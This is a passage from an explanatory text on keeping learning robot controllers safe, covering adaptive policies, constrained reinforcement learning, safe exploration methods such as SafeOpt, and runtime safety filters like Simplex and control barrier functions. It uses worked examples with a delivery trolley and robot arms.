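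Dynamics that change over time are especially troublesome for a deployed robot. The formula for σ² uses the situations in which the robot collected data, but not the errors it measured there. If half the stored measurements come from good brakes and half from brakes that have lost half their force, the mean settles near three quarters of the original force. The band around the mean keeps narrowing as data accumulate, even though it contains neither the old value nor the new one. It widens in response to this conflict only if engineers refit the kernel or the noise.

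Engineers can make time an input to the model, so that old data count for less, or retrain the model when its predictions start to fail. Both methods leave fewer relevant measurements, which widens the model's uncertainty band and makes the robot slow down until it has collected more. Discarding data also saves computation, because the time needed to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Schoellig and colleagues still list continual learning that preserves guarantees as future work.

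### Training a controller in simulation

Reinforcement learning can produce a controller without any explicit model of the robot's dynamics. The software changes a neural network's parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely, aiming to maximise the expected total reward:

E[Σ γᵏ r(x(k), u(k))],

where r is now the reward at each step and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

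This takes far more practice than a real robot could withstand. Kumar and colleagues trained Rapid Motor Adaptation, the walking controller described earlier as an example of a frozen policy, on 1.2 billion simulated time steps in about 24 hours on a desktop computer. At 100 commands a second, a real robot would need to walk for 139 days to get the same amount of practice.

A policy that works in simulation may fail on hardware. Kumar and colleagues give three reasons: the robot differs from its simulated model, real ground varies more than simulated ground, and simulators represent contact and soft surfaces poorly. A common remedy, domain randomisation, trains a single policy on many simulated robots with different masses, friction and motor strengths, but this tends to make the policy overly cautious.

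Rapid Motor Adaptation avoids this by giving the policy z, an eight-number summary of current conditions. During training, one network computes z from 17 values from the simulator, including the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, and the friction. Those values are unavailable on the real robot, so a second network estimates z from recent motion, and only that estimate changes.

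The estimate does not have to be physically correct. A heavy load and weak motors can have similar effects on a leg, so it doesn't matter which one the eight numbers reflect if the same action suits both. This partly avoids the problem of telling mass from friction. In simulated tests with changing conditions, the policy succeeded in 73.5% of trials, close to the 76.2% it reached when given the true facts. Estimating the 17 facts directly gave 56.5%, and domain randomisation gave 62.4%. A method that needed 40,000 samples to adapt reached 41.7%, below the 52.1% without adaptation, because conditions kept changing before it could adapt.

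On hardware, the 12 kg robot carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although it had trained with loads of at most 6 kg. It also crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In a recorded run, the estimate changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed while the surface was slippery.

### A payload test from 2026

Eight numbers without physical units are difficult for an engineer to check. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) use a similar design, but their second network estimates quantities an engineer can interpret, including the extra mass on the robot's body and the range of each joint. They tested it on a 15.7 kg four-legged Go2 robot walking forwards on flat ground. They added battery packs as the extra load and used software to restrict the joints of one front leg. A trial failed if the robot fell or a joint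 moved too fast. The table gives success rates over ten trials for each condition.

| Condition | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |
| One leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 20% | 80% |
| One leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 0% | 30% |

When the load or the joint range changed during a walk, the estimates settled within about 0.4 seconds. The improvement is large, but ten trials is a small sample, and five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

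The 5 kg load was also well inside the range of −3 to +7 kg used in training, yet the robot failed half the time. Kumar and colleagues' robot, by contrast, succeeded with twice the largest load it had trained on. Engineers therefore can't tell from the training range where a policy is safe, and they have to test the real robot with the loads it will carry.

Other frozen policies adapt without a separate estimator. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) describes a drone controller with only 2,084 parameters, whose internal memory adjusts to a new drone within milliseconds. The paper reports tests on ten real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kg.

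Some changes exceed what a frozen policy can handle. *SHOES* (2026) compares ways of adapting a legged robot to wearing flat shoes, with scores based on its barefoot performance. The frozen policy scored 67.0. Training a small added part for 30,000 steps, or ten minutes at 50 commands a second, raised the average to 93.5. But three of the four alternative training methods averaged slightly below the frozen policy. Training on hardware also brings the risks of trial and error, which the next section covers.

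### Why a trained policy carries no guarantee

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a policy can score well despite rare disasters. Kumar and colleagues used a reward with ten terms, which favoured forward motion and penalised wasted effort, hard footfalls and slipping. A fall ended the simulated walk, so the policy lost its later rewards, but no constraint ruled out falling. A fast policy that falls once in a thousand walks may well score higher than a slow one that never falls.

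The policy also outputs a command without an error band, so engineers have no margin by which to tighten a constraint. They could try to prove afterwards that the policy is safe, but its commands depend on half a second of history, which for Rapid Motor Adaptation contains 2,100 numbers. Exact methods for computing every reachable state were already difficult to apply in six dimensions in 2020. A successful proof would apply to the simulated robot, and to the real one only as far as the simulator is accurate.

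Adaptation also takes time. Li and colleagues' estimates need 0.4 seconds to settle, and until then the policy acts on outdated information. A trolley moving at 2 metres per second would travel 0.8 metres in that time.

Engineers can at least test a frozen policy and its estimator together before the robot enters service. But to enforce a constraint, they have to add something outside the policy, such as the safety filters that a later section covers.

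The table compares the methods. It assumes that the software works as designed and that the sensors measure the robot's state correctly.

| Method | What changes in use | What is guaranteed | Under which assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares estimation | A few physical quantities, such as mass | Estimates converge to the true values | The equation is right, noise averages out and commands vary enough |
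| Model-reference adaptive control | Controller settings | Tracking error shrinks to zero, but settings may stay wrong | Suitable settings exist and there are no outside disturbances |
| Adaptive control with projection or leakage | Controller settings, within limits | Settings stay bounded, with some lasting error | Disturbances stay bounded |
| Model predictive control with a fixed error bound | The plan; the model only if engineers update it | Constraints hold in every case | The true error never exceeds the bound, and each plan ends in a safe set |
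| Model predictive control with a Gaussian process | The plan; also the stored data and the band if learning continues | Constraints hold with a chosen probability | The kernel and noise model are right, the dynamics stay the same and the band is correct over the whole plan |
| Frozen policy trained in simulation | Nothing | Nothing | None; test results apply only to similar conditions |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation and similar policies | The estimated hidden variable | Nothing | None; test results apply only to similar conditions |
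| Policy that keeps training on the robot | Network parameters | Nothing | None; each change calls for new tests |

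## Can a robot try new behaviour without causing harm?

A robot that trains its policy on its own hardware has to try new actions. Suppose the delivery trolley has only gone down a ramp at 1 metre per second. To learn whether it can go down at 1.5, it has to drive at a speed for which it has no data, so its model can't reliably predict whether it will skid. If the trolley avoids every uncertain action, it learns nothing new. Safe exploration means trying untested behaviour to learn from it while staying within the safety constraints.

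Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a robot generally cannot try new behaviour safely without prior knowledge, because nobody can show that a policy is safe on a robot they know nothing about. Methods for safe exploration therefore start from something engineers already know, such as a safe setting or a cautious policy. They differ in how much harm they permit while the robot explores.

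Many laboratories use simpler precautions. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the software limits the robot's workspace, scales down its commands and ends an attempt if the arm stays outside the limits for several steps in a row. This keeps the arm over the table but doesn't stop it from crushing something there.

### Limiting the average cost

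Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance, and each step earns a reward. The constrained version combines this with the budget on expected cost described earlier, and looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ r(x(k), u(k))]  subject to  E[Σ c(x(k), u(k))] ≤ d.

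Both sums run over one episode, such as one delivery. If c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the constraint limits the expected number of collisions per delivery to d.

Even a limit of 0.01 collisions per episode allows 100 collisions over 10,000 episodes. The limit doesn't require them to be minor or evenly spread, so all 100 could happen at the same blind corner. If cutting that corner saves time, the policy that maximises reward will collide as often as the limit allows.

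To train such a policy, the software commonly puts a price λ on each unit of cost, known as a Lagrange multiplier. It maximises E[Σ r] − λE[Σ c] and adjusts the price after each batch of episodes:

λ(new) = max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

Here C is the collision rate in the latest batch of deliveries, and η sets how fast the penalty for collisions changes. If the trolley collided in 3 of its last 100 deliveries, C is 0.03, so the penalty rises and the next policy gives up some speed to avoid collisions. But the penalty rises only after collisions have happened, and if it starts at zero, the trolley begins training as if collisions didn't matter. Small limits are also hard to check, because after 100 deliveries without a collision the true rate could still be about 3%.

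Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that standard methods of this kind do not guarantee safety during learning. In a simulated test reported in *CAPSULE* (2026), a method with a Lagrange multiplier broke the constraint more often than any other method, and earned higher rewards because it did so.

Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. set a stricter requirement, that the expected cost stay within d in every training episode, including the first. This rules out a disastrous start, but the limit still applies to an average, so a policy that collides once in 100 deliveries would meet a limit of 0.01 in every episode.

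The constraint g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0, applied to every step of training, allows no collisions. Setting d to zero would have the same effect, since costs can't be negative. But the proof by Vignola and colleagues requires a starting policy whose expected cost is below d by a positive margin, and no policy can do that when d is zero. Both papers leave constraints on individual states for future work.

### Widening a known safe region

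*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) describes an older method, SafeOpt, which works outwards from settings that engineers know to be safe. It keeps every test above a safety threshold with high probability, but can adjust only a few settings.

Suppose the trolley must stop at least half a metre from a shelf. It always starts braking 1.5 metres away, and engineers want to find the highest safe approach speed. They know that 1 metre per second is safe. On a test run at that speed, the trolley stops 1 metre from the shelf. The software allows 0.1 metres for measurement error, so it treats the clearance as at least 0.9 metres.

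To judge a speed that the trolley hasn't tried, the software needs an assumption about smoothness. Suppose the clearance can change by at most 2 metres for each metre per second of speed. A new speed x′ then counts as safe if some speed x that is already in the safe region satisfies

l(x) − L |x − x′| ≥ h,

where l is the lower bound on clearance at speed x, L is the maximum rate of change and h is the threshold. At 1.2 metres per second, the left side is 0.9 − 2 × 0.2, or exactly 0.5, so the trolley may try that speed but nothing faster. The test at 1.2 gives a clearance of 0.78 metres and a lower bound of 0.68, which extends the region to 1.29. The next test extends it to about 1.32.

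The steps shrink as the clearance approaches the threshold, and the region stops growing near 1.34 metres per second, below the true limit of 1.41. Repeated tests can close part of this gap by reducing the measurement error.

SafeOpt must also choose which safe setting to test next. It uses a Gaussian process, introduced earlier as a way to learn a model's errors, to put upper and lower bounds on the performance of each setting. A safe setting is a candidate if it might be the best one, meaning its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound, or if testing it might widen the safe region. SafeOpt tests the candidate with the widest gap between its bounds. The 2015 version uses one measured quantity for both performance and safety. Sui and colleagues evaluated it on film recommendations and on spinal cord stimulation for patients with spinal injuries.

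The safety of each test depends heavily on L. If the trolley's wheels begin to skid at 1.25 metres per second, the clearance may fall much faster than the assumption allows, and the software would wrongly approve 1.29. If engineers cautiously set L to 10, the first step goes only from 1 to 1.04. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises earlier methods for adding this critical setting and proposes relying on the Gaussian process alone. Engineers then have one fewer number to choose, but the bounds are reliable only if the kernel is well chosen.

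The bounds in SafeOpt's proof, like other early bounds for Gaussian processes, are far too wide for practical use. For ten tests and a 5% chance of failure, the formula typically gives a bound of more than 200 standard deviations on each side of the prediction.

Even with perfect bounds, SafeOpt may never find the best setting. Suppose the trolley carries soup across a floor with evenly spaced seams. At 1.5 metres per second, the bumps match the rhythm at which the soup sloshes, and it spills. At 1.8, they no longer match, and the soup stays in the bowl. SafeOpt can't reach 1.8 from the slower safe speeds, because each new setting must be close to one already in the safe region, and the speeds in between are unsafe. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only that it will find the best setting reachable from the safe start.

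According to Wendl and colleagues, safe methods of this kind have worked on real systems but can handle only a few parameters. Three parameters with ten candidate values each already give 1,000 combinations, and even a small neural network has thousands of parameters.

### A race car among tyres

Vignola and colleagues use a learned model of the robot to explore with larger policies. Their software draws several versions of the model that are all plausible given the data. It accepts a policy only if the expected cost stays within budget in every version:

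J(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ  for m = 1, …, M.

J is the expected total cost of an episode under policy π, f_m is the m-th version of the model, and Δ is a margin for error. The software rejects a policy if the car would slide into a tyre in any of the M versions, even if the average prediction is acceptable. It also requires the policy to pass through states where the model's predictions are uncertain enough for the data to be useful. The search ends when no policy can meet both requirements.

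The researchers tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a point behind some tyres. The software sent 60 commands a second. They set a limit of 15 on the kinetic energy lost in collisions, which allowed light contact with the tyres. Before learning began, they recorded 25,000 steps of driving, or about seven minutes, with a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes, and they ran the experiment three times.

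Vignola and colleagues report that the car stayed within its budget throughout and earned more reward than the starting policy. A comparison version, which required only the average of the cost predictions to stay within budget, had higher costs. The paper gives the energy lost, averaged over the three runs, but not how often the car touched a tyre. The average could also hide a high-cost episode in one run.

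The safety proof doesn't cover this experiment, because it assumes that the model is a Gaussian process and the car used five neural networks. The proof also assumes that the software draws enough versions of the model for at least one to be close to the truth. The five networks all learned from the same driving, so they could all make the same wrong prediction for a wet floor. The method also works in episodes, and somebody has to return the car to its starting point after each one. A hospital trolley would have to learn without these resets.

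Wendl and colleagues had earlier used a similar race car with a different safeguard, a cautious policy trained in a simulator. At each step, the software adds the safety penalty so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further penalty if the car takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total exceeds a set limit, the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 10 and the penalty so far is 4, the car can take the new action when the estimate is 5, but not if uncertainty pushes the estimate up to 7. Over five runs, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of the cautious policy while keeping its average penalty within the limit. The method requires a cautious policy that is safe under every plausible model, which may be hard to obtain for a robot that works around people.

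### Plugging in a USB connector

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) had a robot arm learn to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a computer's main board. They counted unsafe events, in which the arm entered a forbidden area of the board or pressed too hard.

Before each action, a neural network estimates the risk that it will lead to a violation, now or later. The risk follows a recursive rule:

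risk now = c + (1 − c) γ × (expected risk at the next step),

where c is 1 for a violation and γ is slightly below 1. An action that is harmless in itself therefore gets a high score if it usually leads to trouble. The network also estimates how much evidence it has for its prediction. If the risk is too high or the evidence too thin, a recovery policy replaces the action and moves the arm to a safer position. The next section covers such overrides more generally.

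Each method learned in three separate three-hour sessions. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per session and the final policy's success rate over 50 attempts per session.

| Method | Unsafe events in three hours | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no safeguard | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Override when an established risk estimate is high | 35 | 68% |
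| Override when SEVI's risk estimate is high | 32 | 66% |
| Override when SEVI's risk or uncertainty is high | 15 | 83% |

Checking for uncertainty made the biggest difference and didn't slow learning. But 15 events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes. This may be acceptable for a connector on a laboratory bench, but it would not be for a robot that helps a patient out of bed. Shithil and Liu say that the method can't guarantee zero violations.

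The risk network also misses some violations. In familiar conditions, it detected 82% of the runs that ended in a violation, but only 57% with unfamiliar objects nearby and different cable layouts. A robot in service would need to learn in new conditions like these.

The method also needs a lot of preparation. People gave 50 demonstrations of the task and 200 of how to recover from near-failures, and the researchers used 50 failed attempts to set the thresholds. Engineers can let a robot fail repeatedly with a cheap connector, but they can't let it injure people to collect data. Because the software overrides actions when it has little evidence to judge them by, the robot mainly learns to do its task better in situations whose dangers it has already learned.

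A related method, *SafeExplorer* (2026), has not yet been tested on hardware. It uses a hand-designed safe region and a recovery controller to reduce falls while a simulated four-legged robot learns, but the recovery controller can itself fail. According to the paper, the method doesn't replace hardware safety mechanisms, human supervision or emergency stops.

### When the task requires contact

When a task requires the robot to touch things without pressing too hard, the safety constraint g should limit force instead of distance. A rule that the arm must keep its distance from everything would make the USB task impossible. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveys learning for tasks that need sustained, changing contact, such as grinding a surface, cutting vegetables and massaging a person. In these tasks, motion and force depend closely on each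 other.

One limit on force is not enough. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting its size, how quickly it changes and its impulse, which is force multiplied by time. A 100-newton (N) tap lasting a hundredth of a second may crack a screen, although its impulse is only 1 newton-second. A 5 N push lasting two seconds has an impulse of 10 newton-seconds and may slide the device off the table. The limits also have to vary by place. If a plug needs 15 N to go in and a cable beside the socket may tolerate no more than 5 N, applying the cable's limit everywhere would make the task impossible.

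Engineers can enforce part of this by limiting the arm's stiffness. Under impedance control, the arm behaves like a spring that pulls the gripper towards a target position:

F = K (x_target − x),

where K is the stiffness. A position error that is harmless in open space becomes a force when a surface blocks the way. If the target lies 5 millimetres inside a rigid surface and K is 10,000 newtons per metre, the arm presses with 50 N. At 1,000 newtons per metre, it presses with 5 N.

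Limiting the stiffness K and the target position is especially useful for exploration, because it bounds the harm an untested action can do. If the software restricts K to at most 1,000 N/m and the target to at most 5 millimetres beyond the surface, the steady force cannot exceed 5 N, whatever the policy outputs. Zhang and colleagues find that learned policies for contact tasks mostly set target positions, forces or stiffness, and leave the motor torques to a conventional controller.

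The formula doesn't cover the first impact. Suppose the moving part of the arm acts like a mass m of 4 kg and hits a surface with a stiffness k of 10,000 newtons per metre at speed v. Setting the kinetic energy equal to the energy stored in the compressed surface gives a peak force of v√(mk). That is 100 N at half a metre per second and 4 N at 2 centimetres per second, so the arm has to slow down before any expected contact. The survey also describes energy tanks, which are software limits on how much energy the controller may put into the robot's surroundings. They prevent a learned policy from gradually building up a dangerous force.

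Proving that these limits will hold is difficult because contact changes the equations of motion. An arm can move freely, hit a surface, stick to it or slide along it, and Zhang and colleagues explain that a proof based on one smooth function often fails when the arm switches between these states. *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that lets a robot learn how stiff to be and guarantees that every trial is stable, but only for motion through free space. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) adds that brief forces and uncertain friction make it hard to write precise constraints.

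*SHaRe-RL* (2025) uses software to limit the force a robot applies while it learns industrial assembly, with a separate limit for each direction of motion. The limit is high while the arm moves freely and shrinks once the sensors detect contact, so that the force settles at a lower value. The analysis assumes perfectly rigid contact, an assumption that would not hold for a rubber seal. Because the limit shrinks only after contact, the first impact still depends on how fast the arm was moving.

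## Can a fixed safety layer protect a robot whose controller keeps changing?

A limit on an arm's stiffness caps its steady force whatever the policy outputs, so it works just as well after the policy changes. Engineers can extend the idea to other hazards by letting the learned controller change freely and putting a fixed safety filter between it and the motors. This small component checks each proposed action and changes any that would take the robot out of the safe set.

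Control engineers call this runtime assurance, and it already protects pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

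Like that system, which needs no model of how the pilot flies, a robot's filter can work without a model of its neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to verify the filter again when they change the main controller. For a robot that retrains every night, this would remove much of the retesting, at least for the hazards that the filter covers. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats such filters as a complement to testing and verification.

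### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture is an early form of runtime assurance. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. Simplex pairs an advanced controller, which may be learned, with a simple backup controller. A decision module monitors the robot and switches to the backup when the robot gets close to an unsafe state. Engineers certify the backup and the decision module in advance. On a delivery robot, the backup might only brake in a straight line.

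The advanced controller can use only those states from which the backup can recover, so a weak backup restricts it to few states. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) therefore prepare several backups and let the software choose between them based on the robot's current situation. They report that a mobile robot with this design stayed safe when they injected faults, and also when its advanced controller was a network trained to imitate recorded driving.

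In the traditional design, the backup stays in control once it takes over, so a learning robot would stop gaining experience after its first mistake. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the neural network when doing so is safe, and retrains the network while the system runs. But if control returns too soon, the robot may switch rapidly between driving and braking, which wears out its motors. One remedy, described by Hobbs and colleagues, is to keep the backup in control until a separate condition holds, such as a fixed time passing or a person resetting the system.

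A complicated backup is hard to certify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace this certification. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

### Correcting an action with a barrier function

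Simplex offers a choice between the policy's action and the backup's. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter accepts an action only if the next state satisfies

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x(k)),  0 < γ ≤ 1.

If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. The number γ is the share of the remaining margin that the robot may use up in one step. If the policy's action fails the test, the filter picks the nearest action that passes:

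minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²  subject to the barrier condition.

Suppose a robot is 0.9 metres from a person who is standing still. It is moving towards them at 1.2 metres per second and must stay at least 0.4 metres away. If d is the distance, v the speed and a the strongest braking, the robot needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is

h = d − v²/(2a) − 0.4.

With braking of 2 metres per second squared, h is 0.9 − 0.36 − 0.4, or 0.14, so the robot could stop with 14 centimetres to spare. If the robot kept the same speed for the next tenth of a second, as the policy proposes, h would fall to 0.02. With γ at 0.5, h has to stay at 0.07 or above, so the filter replaces the proposal with gentle braking of about 0.8 metres per second squared. With γ at 1, the robot could keep its speed for that step but would have to brake at about 1.6 in the next one. With γ at 0.1, it would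 have to brake at about 1.7 immediately. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier, which leaves the policy less freedom near the limit.

Hobbs and colleagues expect such filters to produce smoother motion than a switch, but Jäger and colleagues list rapid, jerky corrections among filters' drawbacks.

### When the model behind the filter is wrong

Now suppose the robot is carrying a heavy load that cuts its maximum braking to 1.2 metres per second squared. It needs 0.6 metres to stop, so the true value of h is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.4, or −0.10. Even if it immediately braked as hard as possible, it would stop 0.3 metres from the person.

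However, the filter's formula still contains the old braking figure for a, so the filter does the arithmetic correctly but gets 0.14 and orders only gentle braking. If the load weakens every braking command in the same proportion, and γ is 0.5, the robot stops about 0.2 metres from the person, half the required distance. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system differs significantly from it.

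A learned policy can cause this departure itself. For example, it might learn to carry two crates at once to save a trip. Every speed and turn it proposes may pass the filter, but the second crate has changed how well the robot brakes. Engineers can therefore skip re-verifying the filter after an update only if the new policy can't change the quantities in the filter's model, or if the filter already allows for the worst such change.

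Engineers can allow for this by setting a to 1.2 permanently. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot would then have to start slowing at least 1 metre from the person, instead of 0.76 metres, even when empty. Alternatively, the software can re-estimate the load during operation, using the methods in the section on control. This lets the robot move faster when it is empty, but the filter is no longer fixed, and overestimating the braking would cause the same accident. A reasonable compromise is to let the estimate vary only within a range that engineers have tested, use the pessimistic end of the estimate's uncertainty, and stop the robot if its braking falls below the tested range.

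### The distance rule for industrial robots

Industrial robots that work near people often follow an older rule, called speed and separation monitoring. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, gives a formula for the distance a robot must keep (a later section covers the rule's legal status). In simplified form, it is

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

Here v_h is the speed at which the person may approach and v_r is the robot's speed. T_r is the time the robot takes to detect the person and react, T_s is the time it then takes to stop, and B is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions. If the person comes closer than S, the robot has to stop or slow down enough that the current distance is sufficient.

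For the same robot, suppose the reaction time is 0.1 seconds and C and Z add up to 0.4 metres. If the person may walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, a common design value, S is 1.12 + 0.12 + 0.36 + 0.4, or 2 metres. The barrier function allowed the robot, moving at the same speed as before, to get within 0.76 metres of the person, mainly because it was designed for a person standing still. An engineer could also include the person's walking speed and the robot's reaction time in h, which would give a similar distance.

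Like the stopping clearance described in the section on planning, the rule needs no learned prediction of where people will go. But it depends on the braking model, as the filter does. With the heavy load, the robot takes 1 second to stop instead of 0.6, and S rises to about 2.9 metres. A robot that kept using the 2-metre figure would leave about 0.9 metres too little separation. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) cites a version for robot arms in which the safety zone's size changes with the arm's stopping time.

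### Finding the safe set of a complicated robot

The braking robot's safe set has a one-line formula, but the safe set of an arm with six joints does not. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute it numerically. The method starts from the states that violate the constraint and works backwards to find every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. Engineers can also run the calculation for the worst disturbance at every moment, within a stated bound.

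The calculation usually covers the possible states with a grid. The braking robot's state has only two variables, distance and speed, so a grid with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 points. A six-joint arm has 12 variables, so the same method would need 10^24 points. Finding a barrier function can take less computation, but Schoellig and colleagues note that it is generally difficult for nonlinear systems and usually gives a smaller safe set than the largest possible one.

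A predictive safety filter avoids the large calculation by planning while the robot runs. At each step, it looks for a short sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal, satisfies the constraints throughout and ends in a small safe set that engineers already know:

minimise ‖u(0) − u_policy‖²  subject to  g(x(i), u(i)) ≤ 0 for i = 0, …, T − 1, and x(T) in the known safe set.

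For an arm, the known safe set could be the positions where it is at rest and touching nothing. If a suitable plan can start with the policy's action, the filter passes that action through unchanged. The filter needs enough computing power to search for a plan at every step, and its model has to be accurate over the whole plan.

### A learned safe set on a robot arm

Lunardi and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the safe set. This lets the controller plan towards a much larger set of states than those in which the arm is at rest. The network takes the arm's joint angles and direction of motion and predicts the highest speed from which the arm can still stop without hitting anything. Engineers then reduce that speed by a margin to allow for the network's errors.

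Generating the training data still took much longer as joints were added, about 10 hours for four moving joints and about 72 hours for five. The resulting sets were also slightly wrong. The researchers tested 100,000 states near the boundary of each set, where errors are most likely, and 0.91% of them for four joints and 0.72% for five failed the formal requirement that some action must keep the robot in the set.

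They respond by weakening the requirement, letting the arm leave the set for a limited number of steps, provided that it obeys the safety constraints and can return. With the loosest version of this rule, the failures fell to 0.02% and 0.07%. The controller also keeps at least one state in its current plan inside the set. If it can't find a new plan that does this, it follows the old plan to that state and then stops the arm.

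In 400 simulated reaching tasks, the best version failed less than 2% of the time when the margin on the network's speeds was above 30%. A simpler controller, which planned every movement to end at rest, never failed but was worse at reaching and holding the target. Failures became more common when Lunardi and colleagues changed the simulated arm's masses without updating the controller, similar to how the barrier function failed under the heavy load.

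The researchers then tested the method on a real six-joint Unitree Z1 arm. The arm followed a handheld box that a person deliberately moved towards obstacles, and the researchers recorded no constraint violations. However, the obstacles didn't move, and because of friction in the joints, the researchers ran the controller without feedback. It planned each step from its own previous prediction instead of the arm's measured position, so the test doesn't show how well it would recover if the arm strayed from the plan. The arm's target position was 15 centimetres from the box, but no constraint enforced that gap to protect the person's hand.

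### A certified plan behind a learned motion

Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, reduce the calculation differently. They model only the position and speed of the end of the arm, and divide the possible values into cells. For each cell and each acceleration, the software works out every cell the arm could reach next, allowing for a bounded disturbance. It then works backwards to find the cells from which the arm can reach its goal without a collision, and stores the permitted accelerations in a table.

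While the arm runs, a separate controller follows a motion learned from demonstrations. If every cell the arm could reach next is in the table, the software allows the proposed action. Otherwise, it chooses a permitted acceleration that keeps the arm close to the learned motion. The table doesn't depend on how the motion was learned, so engineers could retrain the motion without changing the table, as long as the goal, the obstacles and the arm stay the same.

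In 300 simulated trials, including 217 with obstacles, the arm never collided and completed 95.67% of its tasks. With a filter based on barrier functions, it collided in 18% of trials and completed 65.67% of its tasks. The researchers had relaxed that filter's constraints so that it could always find an answer, so the result doesn't show that barrier functions are generally unsafe. After 217 trials with obstacles and no collisions, the true collision rate in such trials could still be as high as about 1.4%, at 95% confidence.

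In the hardware test, a Franka FR3 arm traced a C-shaped path while a person pushed it off course. The arm returned to the path and stopped within 1 centimetre of its goal each time. It also avoided a moving obstacle, but the obstacle was virtual, so the test did not include errors in detecting a real one. The software requested an updated plan every 400 milliseconds. At the 0.4 metres per second allowed in the simulations, an arm travels 16 centimetres in that time.

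The guarantee holds only if the obstacle model matches the real surroundings and the arm's actual acceleration stays within the disturbance bound. The table also leaves out the individual joints, and some simulated tasks failed because a joint reached its limit. More seriously, in the version for moving obstacles, the arm may carry out the unchecked action if the software finds no safe plan in time. A robot near people should instead default to a stop that engineers have tested.

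### Robots that cannot simply stop

Braking is not a safe backup for a legged robot in mid-stride or an aircraft in flight. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the known safe set can contain repeated motions as well as positions of rest. For example, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles in clear airspace. A legged robot could similarly step in place or settle into a stable stance, but engineers have to show that it can do so from any point in its stride. Lunardi and colleagues leave legged robots to future work because the sudden forces of footfalls are particularly hard to handle.

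Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, tested a backup walking controller on a real four-legged robot that kept learning. The learner controls the robot only in a region well inside the safety limits. When the robot reaches the edge of that region, the backup, a physics-based controller called the teacher, takes over and steers it back. The gap between this edge and the safety limits gives the teacher time to act despite delays in sensing and computing.

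The teacher also updates its model from the latest sensor data each time it takes over. Mao and colleagues report that the robot stayed within its limits when they dropped loads of about 4 pounds (1.8 kg) on its back, kicked it or pushed it sideways. They show this in videos but give no failure rate.

In a simulated course over uneven, icy ground, Mao and colleagues compared the method with two earlier designs that used backup controllers. The robot fell with one and hit something with the other. The teacher alone completed the course in 55.5 seconds, and the learner and teacher together took 45.3. They argue that earlier backups become unreliable when their models don't fit the ground. The paper's proof assumes that the teacher's remaining model error stays within a bound, and they add a mechanism that tries to detect and correct larger errors. For this robot, then, the safety layer had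 to adapt too, while the limits and the method for computing a new backup stayed fixed.

### A learner that relies on its filter

If the filter always brakes in time, the controller may learn that driving straight at people has no bad consequences. Suppose the filter fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the controller needs it on one trip in 1,000, an accident will happen about once in 10 million trips, but if the controller learns to depend on it on every trip, an accident will happen about once in 10,000 trips. Accidents become 1,000 times more common even though the filter is as good as before.

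Designers can discourage this by penalising the learner each time the filter intervenes, or by training it on the filter's chosen action. Mao and colleagues use the second method, storing the filter's actions separately. The closer the robot is to its limits, the more of those actions the learner trains on.

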